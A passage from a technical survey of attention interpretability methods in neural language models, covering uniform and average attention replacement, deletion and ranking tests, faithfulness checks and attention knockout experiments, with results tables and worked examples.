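The opposite disagreement, in which imposing uniform attention preserves accuracy but training with it does not, is much less likely. Setting an ordinary model's weights to $1/n$ turns it into one of the models that uniform training could have produced. If uniform training finds the most accurate of these, imposing uniform attention should reduce accuracy at least as much as training with it does. Exceptions can come from chance or imperfect training. This argument concerns accuracy over a whole dataset. A single prediction can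 stay the same under imposed uniform attention even on a task that needs learned attention, for example if most words in the text carry the same evidence.

### Can attention explain a prediction if the task does not need it?

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their BiLSTM classifier with learned and with uniform attention on six datasets.

| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Difference |
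| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | −0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | −0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | −0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | −0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | −0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | −0.004 |

The smallest differences may be noise. On 20 Newsgroups, the gap is about three of the 334 test posts. Performance fell most on the hospital records. This makes sense if a few words decide the diagnosis, because uniform attention gives each word in an average Diabetes record a weight of only about 0.0005. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the Anemia records are longer than the Diabetes records but performance on them fell less.

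Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. Their main purpose was to narrow the conclusions that Jain and Wallace's results could support. It is fair to choose other datasets when a classifier gains nothing from attention, because training then does little to push it toward good attention weights, and it is unsurprising to find other weights that work equally well.

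The inference fails, however, when it is applied to a particular model. The ordinary model in the "dreadful" example relied on its attention weights for every negative prediction, even though another model could do without them.

Learned attention weights can be stable and informative even when they improve performance only a little. SST gained little from learned attention and Diabetes gained the most, yet the weights varied less across random seeds on SST than on Diabetes records without the diagnosis. On IMDb, where the gain was modest, the simple network in the guide test reached 0.905 with the BiLSTM's learned weights, compared with 0.879 for a BiLSTM with uniform attention.

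### Single texts and pairs of texts

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) ran both tests in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, using classification of single texts, tasks with two texts (such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and translation. They also shuffled the learned weights. The table shows the change from the ordinary model in percentage points of accuracy or, for Multi30k, BLEU points.

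| Dataset | Ordinary score | Trained uniform | Imposed uniform | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST (single text) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (single text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News (single text) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp (single text) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (pair) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (pair) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
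| CNN (pair) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On AG News, attention hardly matters in either test. On IMDB, training with uniform attention raises the error rate from 9.3% to 10.1%, but imposing uniform attention on the ordinary model raises it to 15.6%. Someone who ran only the training test would miss that the ordinary IMDB model depends on its attention weights. SST is the only dataset in the table where imposing uniform attention gave a lower error rate than training with it, and the difference was a negligible 0.2 points.

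Vashishth and colleagues make a different distinction, between single-text classification and tasks that involve text pairs or translation. In a single-text classifier, each attention score depends on one encoded position and fixed parameters. They describe attention in such a model as a gate that scales each position up or down, and argue that its weights therefore do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In pair and translation tasks, the scores also depend on a second text or on the translation so far, and Vashishth and colleagues consider attention a genuine explanation in these cases.

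But a gate that lets "dreadful" through and holds back the other nine words largely determines what the output layer receives. The paper's own imposed tests on IMDB and Yelp show that the gate mattered in the trained models. The comparison with gates is also imprecise, because an ordinary gate scales each position independently, while softmax weights have a fixed total, so increasing one position's weight leaves less for the others.

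The losses on sentence pairs are large because the classifier receives only the weighted sum of vectors from the first sentence. The second sentence can affect the output only through the attention weights, so making them uniform removes all the information the model has about it. The model must then judge whether the second sentence follows from the first using the first alone, and its accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that information from the second sentence passes through the weights, but not that the words with the highest weights are the reasons for the answer, since the classifier could use any pattern of weights that encodes the second sentence. A model with a direct connection from the second sentence to the classifier would probably lose less accuracy.

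Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes in 84% of cases for IMDB and 98.5% for the bAbI stories. When the weights were shuffled, 84% of the sampled IMDB predictions were still correct, compared with 24% on bAbI. The original heatmaps looked sensible on both tasks, so readers could not have told from their plausibility how differently the two models would respond to an edit.

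Whether attention matters depends on the architecture as well as on the number of texts. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, a transformer, accuracy fell substantially on single texts too. They explain that each position in BERT computes its scores from a pair of tokens, so their description of attention as a gate no longer applies.

### Replacing attention with its average

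A transformer without learned attention needs some other rule for combining positions, and equal weights are a crude choice. Hassid and colleagues used each head's own average instead. They ran BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three encoders of the time, over unlabelled texts and averaged each head's attention matrix entry by entry:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h,$$

where $A_i^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ produces for text $i$ and $D$ is the set of texts. They then used $C^h$ for every new input. The value vectors still came from the current text, so each token's vector continued to depend on its neighbours, but the proportions in which a head mixed them no longer changed.

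Next, they froze the altered model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from all its layers. They did the same with the unaltered model, and the average drop of 8% is the difference between the two probes' scores. They also report that no drop exceeded 20%, but this cannot be true of the relative drop for every model and task. The base version of RoBERTa fell from 0.47 to 0.31 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and that is a relative loss of about a third.

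To judge whether an 8% drop is small, we need to know how well a probe does when the heads contribute nothing. Hassid and colleagues measured this by setting the attention matrices to zero. The last column below, calculated from their rounded scores for RoBERTa-base, gives the share of the score gap between zero and ordinary attention that the average patterns preserve.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Average patterns | Zero attention | Share preserved |
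| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Named-entity recognition | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Average patterns preserve nearly all of attention's benefit in recognising names, where the neighbouring words help. They preserve much less on the two tasks that compare sentences, only about a seventh on each in RoBERTa-large. The differences on MRPC are small enough for rounding to affect that share, but the MNLI result agrees with what Vashishth and colleagues found for pairs in a very different architecture. A model comparing two sentences often has to find corresponding words, and their positions change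 from one pair to the next.

### What retraining hides

Using a probe also changes what is being tested, because the probe learns from the altered vectors and can compensate if the edit has shifted or rescaled them. A good score means that a new classifier can still find the information, but the original model might have produced different outputs.

Hassid and colleagues found larger losses when they tested the altered models on predicting hidden words, the task these encoders had been trained on. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. With natural logarithms, this would multiply the perplexity by about 3 to 4.5. They suspect the models had specialised in this task and could not adapt to the edit as easily. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started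 at 3.51, roughly where the worst of the others ended up, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Retraining the model itself makes an even larger difference. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced the attention of a quarter of the heads in a 124-million-parameter language model with average patterns, choosing the heads whose attention varied least between texts. When they did this between 25% and 60% of the way through training and let training continue, perplexity ended about 0.7% higher than in the ordinary model. When they waited until training had finished, it was 8.2% higher. The model worked almost as well with the fixed patterns, but only if the rest of it had time to adjust.

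Changing only a few heads can have little effect on performance, even without retraining. When Li and colleagues fixed 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, a larger language model, scores fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points across five tasks. The losses grew as they fixed more heads.

How much a model needs attention that adapts to the text also changes during training. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. They averaged each head's attention by pair of token types rather than by position, so the average records, for instance, how much attention a head usually sends from "was" to "October". Early in training, replacing every head's attention with this average left the loss on ordinary text unchanged in models of 160 million,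 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The losses of the edited and unedited models diverged around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text, and the gap then widened. This fits the earlier finding by Hassid and colleagues that better encoders lost more performance when average patterns replaced their attention.

### Why equal weights are unusual for a transformer

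Making a head's attention uniform can change the size of its output as well as which words it attends to. Many transformer heads send most of their attention to a sink, often the first token, whose value vector tends to be small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this as an implicit gate, since a head can put its attention on the sink when it has little to contribute.

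Suppose a head attends to 100 tokens. It puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value vector is zero and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99 tokens, whose mean value is $\bar v$. Its output is $0.1\bar v$. Uniform attention reduces the sink's weight to 0.01 and raises the output to $0.99\bar v$, almost ten times as much. The edit was meant only to remove the differences in weight between tokens, so if the prediction changes, the cause may be the larger output instead. The increase is smaller if the other value vectors point in different directions and largely cancel.

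This can affect important heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) replaced the attention weights of single heads in Pythia with those from a later checkpoint. Many of the heads where this had the largest effects attended to the first token from every position.

An average pattern avoids the problem because the sink is in the same place in every text. It also preserves other attention patterns that depend on position. About 90% of the average matrices that Hassid and colleagues examined had a diagonal pattern, in which a token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on BERT-style classification or separator tokens. Hassid and colleagues had first moved the separators to the same positions in every text so that averaging would preserve the attention to them.

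However, the edit cannot detect reliance on such habits. If a head always attends to the previous token, its average pattern is identical to its ordinary one, so the replacement has no effect however important the head is. If another head links verbs to their subjects, which are two words back in half the texts and five words back in the rest, its average pattern splits the attention between the two distances. The edit then removes the link to the subject and substitutes a pattern that the head never produced for any single text.

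### When uniform and average patterns should agree

For one head and the same value vectors, the outputs under the two edits differ by

$$\sum_t \left(\bar\alpha_t - \frac{1}{n}\right) v_t,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the average weight on position $t$. The difference is small if the average pattern is nearly flat, or if the positions it favours have much the same values as the others. Even a large difference may not reach the prediction if later layers ignore it.

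*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the 2025 study that found the same result with both edits, used a task in which flat averages are likely. It trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so each model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

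Some models had heads that attended to places where more brackets had closed than opened. Making attention uniform in all heads made these models less likely to reject badly nested strings, as expected if the heads helped check the nesting. Other models had heads that switched between such places and the remaining brackets, depending on how the string ended. Uniform attention made these models better at rejecting badly nested strings, so the heads had been hindering them. Replacing attention with average patterns had the same two effects. Nesting errors can occur almost anywhere in a string, so a head that follows them probably has no strong preference for particular positions when averaged over many strings.

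The choice of test strings mattered more than the choice between the two edits. Uniform attention lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6% on strings like those in training, but it had substantial effects on unfamiliar strings. A model's response to one set only weakly predicted its response to the other (a correlation of 0.24). Imposing an edit only on familiar inputs can therefore miss a dependence on attention that appears on other inputs.

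The study also edited language models that turn English statements into questions. In 59 of them, it targeted heads that attend to the main auxiliary verb, the word that has to move to the front. Using average patterns changed the models' preference for the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences by +0.002, and using uniform attention changed it by −0.007. Neither change was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that the two edits are interchangeable, because any two edits will have similar effects if the model can do without those heads.

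Uniform and average attention are least likely to give the same result where heads' attention depends strongly on position. The robot-control model π0.5, for example, kept working when its attention weights were replaced with their average at each distance, but hardly ever succeeded with uniform weights. A language model whose heads put much of their attention on a sink would probably show a similar split, because averaging preserves the sink's share while uniform attention spreads it over the whole text.

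## What does deleting the most attended items show?

Uniform and average patterns change all the attention weights at once, so they cannot show whether the words highlighted in a heatmap are the ones that mattered. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the item with the most attention and checks whether this changes the output more than removing another item does. Serrano and Smith ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2019.

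### Removing one item

They trained 24 classifiers on four datasets. One dataset has questions from Yahoo Answers, labelled with ten topics, and the others have reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, labelled with five or ten ratings. Half the models were hierarchical attention networks, which attend to the words in each sentence to build a sentence vector and then attend to the sentences. The other half were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Each design had three versions, one with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes an item only with its close neighbours, and one with no encoder.

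Serrano and Smith edited only the final attention layer, after the encoder had run. They set a weight to zero and renormalised the rest so that the summed vector would not shrink. The items they deleted were therefore encoded vectors, one per sentence in the hierarchical models and one per word position in the flat ones. The test can show that the vector for the third sentence, for example, mattered to the output layer, but not which words the evidence in that vector came from. Serrano adds in her thesis, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (2024), that the experiment therefore has no known right answer, because nobody knows where the encoder has put the information. Researchers can only compare items, or rankings of items, with one another.

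For each text, Serrano and Smith deleted the most attended item and, separately, a different item chosen at random. The table shows the results for hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Only deleting the top item flips the decision | Only deleting the random item does | Each does | Neither does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
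| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two deletions flipped the decision, it was the deletion of the top item in 74% (Amazon) to 90% (IMDB) of cases. Deleting the random item may flip the decision relatively often on Amazon because the reviews are so short that the random item is often the one with the second-largest weight. Deleting the top item also changed the output probabilities more than deleting the random item in the vast majority of texts, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights. This supports the modest claim that a vector with a larger weight tends to affect the output more.

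But the effects were often small. Deleting the top sentence flipped only 9% to 14% of decisions. Even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random sentence's, deleting one often had almost the same effect as deleting the other. Serrano and Smith found this surprising in models that attend to so few sentences, and suggested that several sentences may each carry enough evidence for the decision.

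### How redundancy hides reliance

The four-token classifier shows how this can happen. Deleting token 1 and renormalising lowers the logit from 3.0 to 0.67, so the prediction stays positive. Deleting token 2 instead, which carries the same evidence, leaves it at 2.89. Deleting both lowers it to −1 and makes the prediction negative. The separate deletions lower the logit by 2.33 and 0.11, a total of 2.44, but the joint deletion lowers it by 4. Neither token appears necessary when deleted alone, although the positive prediction depends entirely on these two tokens.

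Redundancy has the opposite effect if the experimenter keeps one item and deletes the rest. With only token 1 left, the logit is 4, so that token is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Therefore, if deleting an item does not flip the decision, that is poor evidence that the model did not use it.

### Deleting items until the decision flips

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith deleted items one after another from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed, and recorded what fraction of the items they had removed. If another ranking flips the decision with fewer deletions, the most attended items were not the smallest set that the decision needed. They compared four rankings:

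- by attention weight;
- at random;
- by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- by the product of that gradient and the attention weight.

The order matters even in a small example. If the four tokens keep their values of 4, 4, 0 and −2 but the attention weights are 0.6, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.08, the logit is 2.72.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | Logit after each deletion | Deletions needed |
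| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 1, 3, 2 | 0.80, 1.60, −2 | 3 |
| Gradient times attention | 1, 2 | 0.80, −0.57 | 2 |
| Gradient (tokens 1 and 2 tie) | 2, 1 | 2.55, −0.57 | 2 |

The experimenter deletes tokens in order of attention weight, highest first, so the neutral token 3 is deleted second. This moves the logit further from the point where the prediction flips, because token 2 receives some of the freed attention.

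In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than attention to flip the model's decision on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where it needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer deletions than the gradient. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product was often the best of the three.

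The difference extends beyond items with tiny weights at the bottom of the list. Serrano and Smith also added up the original attention weights of the deleted items. For most models, the gradient-based rankings flipped the decision after removing a share of attention that was typically at least 0.25 lower than the share removed using the attention ranking. Serrano points out that the gradient-based rankings must often have skipped items that a reader of the heatmap would consider important.

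The gradient was less successful at choosing a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than deleting the most attended item. In all 24, deleting the product's top item flipped more decisions than deleting the most attended item. The example leads us to expect this, since the gradient may rank token 2 first even though that token receives little attention.

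The predicted class flipped surprisingly late under every ranking. For some models, the median text kept its class until all or nearly all of the items were gone. If no deletion changed the class, Serrano and Smith replaced the attention layer's output with a zero vector, and they excluded texts whose class still did not change. Texts that flip only with the zero vector cannot separate good rankings from bad ones, because the order of deletion made no difference. Flips came much sooner in flat models with convolutional encoders than in those with recurrent ones, and sooner still in those with no encoder, which suggests that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions.

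Finding the smallest flipping set takes too much computation for flat models, which attend to hundreds of positions, but not for most of the hierarchical models. A text of six sentences has only 63 non-empty sets of sentences, and testing each one requires only another run of the output layer. Serrano and Smith considered the search too computationally demanding, but they could have used it on those hierarchical models to measure how far attention was from the best possible ranking, instead of comparing attention with another imperfect ranking.

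### Do gradients win because they approximate the edit?

As before, $u_i$ is what position $i$ would add to the logit $z$ if it held all the attention, so in a two-class model with a linear output layer, plain zeroing lowers the logit by $\alpha_i u_i$. For deletion with renormalisation, we can use an identity that *ACCT* (2026), a paper on transferring context between language models, gives for the output of an attention head. It implies that the logit falls by

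$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i - z).$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $u_i$, so the product of gradient and attention is exactly the effect of plain zeroing, and close to the effect of the renormalised deletion that Serrano and Smith scored. The gradient alone omits the weight but ranks items in the same order as $u_i - z$, so it separates those that support the prediction from those that dilute it. A ranking by attention uses only $\alpha_i$, which the model computes before the output layer runs and which is the same whichever class the experimenter asks about.

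This gives the gradient rankings a clear advantage, but it does not undermine Serrano and Smith's main conclusion. If a smaller set of items also flips the decision, the most attended items were not a minimal set, no matter how the experimenter found the smaller one. Serrano and Smith also say that they do not treat the gradient as the true measure of importance. These tests do not show that gradients explain models more faithfully in general, because the tests measure something close to what gradients calculate.

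If this account is right, gradients should lose their advantage when they approximate the deletion less accurately. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak provide such a case in *Reading Why* (2026). They trained small two-layer transformers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then deleted words from attention throughout the model and from the average that feeds its output layer. The table shows how often the answer changed, mostly for a model with ordinary softmax attention. They produced the leave-one-out ranking by deleting each word separately and sorting the words by the result.

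| Ranking | Deleting the top word changes the answer | Deleting the five lowest words does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 55% | 0.3% |
| Attention times gradient | 40% | 3.6% |
| Attention | 34% | 5.2% |
| Rarest content word of the second sentence (several models) | 21–24% | not given |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 28.9% |
| Random (several models) | 5–6% | 19–20% |

Gradient times input, which uses the gradient with respect to a word's embedding, did far worse than attention. The five words it ranked lowest even mattered more than five random ones. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a word from every layer of a transformer is a large change, and its effect on the output passes through nonlinear functions. In Serrano and Smith's models, only a linear layer and a softmax separated the edited attention weights from the output probabilities.

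The leave-one-out row also gives the maximum possible flip rate, which is missing from the 2019 experiments. No single deletion could change the answer for 45% of the sentence pairs, so deleting the most attended item produced 61% of the flips that were possible. Without this maximum, we cannot tell whether Serrano and Smith's flip rates of 9% to 14% are low because the most attended items were poor choices or because no single deletion could have changed the other decisions. Random deletion is also a weak baseline. Deleting the rarest content word of the second sentence, which requires no access to the model, produced well over half as many flips as deleting the most attended item.

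### When the top item counts against the prediction

In the last four-token example, deleting only the neutral token 3 raises the logit from 2.72 to 3.40. A test of decision flips would show no effect, because the model only becomes more confident in its prediction. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would show a change but not its direction. An item can therefore have a large effect on the output without being a reason for the predicted class.

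Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test of the sign, or polarity, of explanation weights. They remove the item with the largest absolute weight and check whether the model's confidence in its original prediction moves in the direction the weight's sign implies. Since attention weights are never negative, attention fails the test whenever the removal raises confidence. In one of their examples, the model classifies a Yelp review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative, but the attention weights don't show that the two phrases affect the prediction in opposite directions.

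To find out why multiplying attention by its gradient helps, Liu and colleagues also tried using only the gradient's sign or only its size. The table gives the share of inputs that failed.

| Explanation weight | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |
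| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise identifying the direction of an effect, but judging by their figures, choosing a different item appears to help at least as much. Multiplying by the sign leaves the same item at the top and only corrects its label. Multiplying by the size keeps every weight positive but can put another item at the top, and this produced fewer failures on all three datasets.

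The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, even a tiny one, so the ratios do not measure how badly attention would mislead a reader. Whether confidence rises or falls can also depend on the edit. Suppose an item has a value of 1 in a text with a logit of 2.72. Plain zeroing lowers the logit, so the item seems to support the prediction, but renormalised deletion raises it because the item's evidence is weaker than the average of what remains. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three methods: cutting the item from the input, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a mask token. Averaging makes the ratios less dependent on one method but hides any differences between the methods.

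### Attention rankings in language models

Serrano and Smith warned that decision flips would be too coarse a measure for language models, because almost any edit might change the next word. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, instead measured how much of the original prediction score survived an edit to the input. They tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, averaged over all heads and layers, and deleted the rest. They compared the result with keeping each of 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction score than the most attended tokens did.

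Attention had a win rate above 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and gradients did in 14. Gradients often favoured function words at the start of a sentence. The ranking of the two methods is the reverse of the 2019 ranking, but the gradients here are taken with respect to the input tokens rather than the weights of a final attention layer. The test also differs, because keeping the top tokens checks whether they are enough for the prediction, and redundancy makes that more likely.

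These win rates are not very stable. For Llama 3.2 on the same kind of sentence-pair task that Tongloy and colleagues used, attention's win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. In five of the 28 cases, switching between the two edits moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. The wording of the prompt could matter as much. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, one change of wording reduced attention's win rate from 72.7% to 43.4%.

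Averaging over all heads may also discard useful information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that such averages do not reliably identify which earlier tokens influenced a language model's output. They instead treat each head's attention as a separate feature and learn from deletion experiments how to combine the heads. The resulting scores perform about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new text, with much less computation. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes a similar predictor for the written reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems. Trained on 200 examples and tested on 1,000 new problems, the predictor produced scores that had a correlation of 0.88 with the likelihoods measured after deleting each token.

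Attention in language models therefore contains a good deal of information about which tokens matter, but researchers had to train on the results of deletions to extract it. Both studies also deleted tokens rather than attention weights. A head may reliably attend to important words even if the model uses those words mainly through other heads, so its attention could predict the effect of deleting a word without causing that effect.

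## How should attention be cut in a transformer with many layers?

Deleting a word from the input removes it from every layer of a language model. Cutting attention to the word is more selective, because the experimenter can choose which positions lose access to it, in which heads and in which layers. These choices hardly arose in the single-layer classifiers of 2019. In a language model they can change the result, because information blocked at one connection can often arrive through another.

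### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to trace how models recall facts. They used two older language models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), with about 1,200 prompts for each. They kept only prompts that the model already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple". The model predicts the next word at the last position, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that position, and only attention moves information between positions. Their experiment has five steps.

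1. They choose the query position that will lose access, which is the last one.
2. They choose the keys to block. These are the subject ("Beats Music") in one run, the words that state the relation in another, and the last position itself in a third.
3. They choose a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.
4. In every head of those layers, they set the attention score from the query $r$ to each blocked key $c$ to minus infinity, $s_{rc} = -\infty$, before the softmax.
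5. They run the rest of the model and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. Then they move the window and repeat.

The same knockout changes some heads much more than others, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight separately in each head. Suppose one head at "by" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Beats", 0.2 to "Music", 0.05 to "is", 0.1 to "owned" and 0.05 to "by" itself. Knocking out the subject, "Beats Music", raises the last three weights to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, five times their original values. In a head that gave the subject only 0.1, the other weights would rise by 11%.

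When attention to a token is blocked, an attention sink can absorb much of the freed weight. If a start token holds 0.7 of the attention and the subject 0.2, blocking the subject raises the start token's share to 0.875 and the remaining words' combined share from 0.1 to only 0.125. But GPT-2 normally has no separate start token. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token is part of the subject, so blocking the subject probably blocks the sink too, which may exaggerate the effect.

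Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Geva and colleagues infer that information about the relation reaches the last position first, and that the model then uses it to extract the right fact about the subject. The two effects came in the same layer order when the prompts swapped the positions of the subject and the relation, so the attention sink is unlikely to explain that order.

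One paper treats a concurrent method, which zeroes value vectors instead of masking attention scores, as having the same blocking effect. But the two edits had clearly different effects in the robot-control model π0.5.

Information about the subject can still reach "by" after a knockout. If "by" cannot attend to "Music" in layers 20 to 28, it may still pick up the information in layer 15 or layer 35. The information may also have moved to "owned", which "by" can still attend to. GPT-2's 48 layers contain 48 direct connections from "by" to "Music" but 2,256 routes through one of the two words between them, because such a word can take up the information in any layer and pass it on in any later one ($2 \times 48 \times 47/2$). Most of these routes may carry nothing useful, but they all stay open even if the experimenter blocks the direct connection in every layer. Closing them means blocking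 every later position from attending to the subject in every layer, which comes close to deleting the subject from the text.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and say it is why they block a window of layers instead of one. They add, correctly, that a connection is still critical if cutting it does harm despite the leakage. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the model used the direct connection in those layers, but a small drop is weak evidence that it did not.

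### Leaving only the first token and the current one

*How Language Models Process Negation* cuts far more connections. From a chosen layer up to the final one, the last token can attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker that carries no meaning. The paper uses prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right word ("dog") a higher logit than the wrong one ("frog"). Without this restriction, six models of around 7 billion parameters were right on 92–97% of the affirmative versions but only about half of the negated ones.

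| Model | Last token's attention to itself and the first token | Accuracy on negated prompts | Accuracy with the restriction | Restriction starts at layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 79.5% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 67.9% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 78.0% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
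| OLMo-2 | 63.9% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The paper cites the shares in the second column as evidence that the restriction is mild. But these are averages over all heads, layers and prompts, and the heads that fetch information from other words are likely to be far below average. The restriction multiplies the total weight on the two remaining positions by about 1.26 in a head with Llama-3.1's average share, but by ten in a head that gave them only 10%.

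Directing attention to the current token can also affect the result. Geva and colleagues checked how often the attention output in at least one layer of GPT-2, converted directly into a word, matched the model's prediction. The rate was 68.2% in the ordinary model, 32.9% when the last position could attend only to itself, and zero when it could attend only to the first token. The last position may have gathered enough information in earlier layers that attending to itself helps turn that information into an answer. Restricting attention in this way stops a layer from bringing in information from other positions, but it can also strengthen the layer's use of information already at the last position.

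The accuracies in the table are the best that each model reached at any starting layer, and the paper describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the layer. The 648 test prompts are 162 questions, each in four wordings. With 162 independent questions, chance alone would move an accuracy near 50% by about 4 percentage points, and picking the best of some 30 layers favors those where chance raised the accuracy. This effect can hardly explain the gain of 17.3 points in Llama-3.1, but it could account for a good part of the 7.8 points in Qwen2.5.

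The larger gains are good evidence that the unedited models relied on late attention, and that information the last token took from other positions in those layers pushed it towards the wrong answer. The edit cuts attention to all the other words at once, so it cannot show which of them was responsible and does not support a heatmap from any one of these layers. Skipping the later layers altogether, including their MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position separately), raised Llama-3.1's accuracy only to 53.6% at best. This suggests that the later layers also do useful work that the attention edit preserves.

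In another experiment, the researchers applied the restriction to a narrow window of Llama-3.1's layers. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the window was centred near layer 14 and rose when it was centred near layer 17. Windows centred much later made little difference. A wider window covering both groups of layers might have shown no effect, even though attention mattered in each.

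### One layer, a window or a cumulative cut

The right width for a window depends on how quickly information can bypass the blocked layers. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compares windows of 1 to 11 layers in models that take in video and sound, using a task where the model must recognise a speaker. Windows of one or three layers gave shallow, noisy drops because information easily bypassed the block through the remaining connections. An 11-layer window gave a drop too wide to show where the flow of information ended. The paper uses seven layers, partly because its 7-billion-parameter models have only 28, so a wider window would cover too much of the network.

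The number of layers cut does not always matter. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) cuts attention in three layers by default in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, and reports that wider windows slightly changed the size of the effects but not the conclusions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection at a time, either in windows of four layers or in every layer, and blocks other connections as controls.

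A cumulative cut adds one layer at a time, starting at the first layer (a forward cut) or the last (a reverse cut). Comparing these with single-layer cuts can reveal how a function is distributed across layers. Suppose a model can take some information from a word only in layers 5 and 20, and no other route exists.

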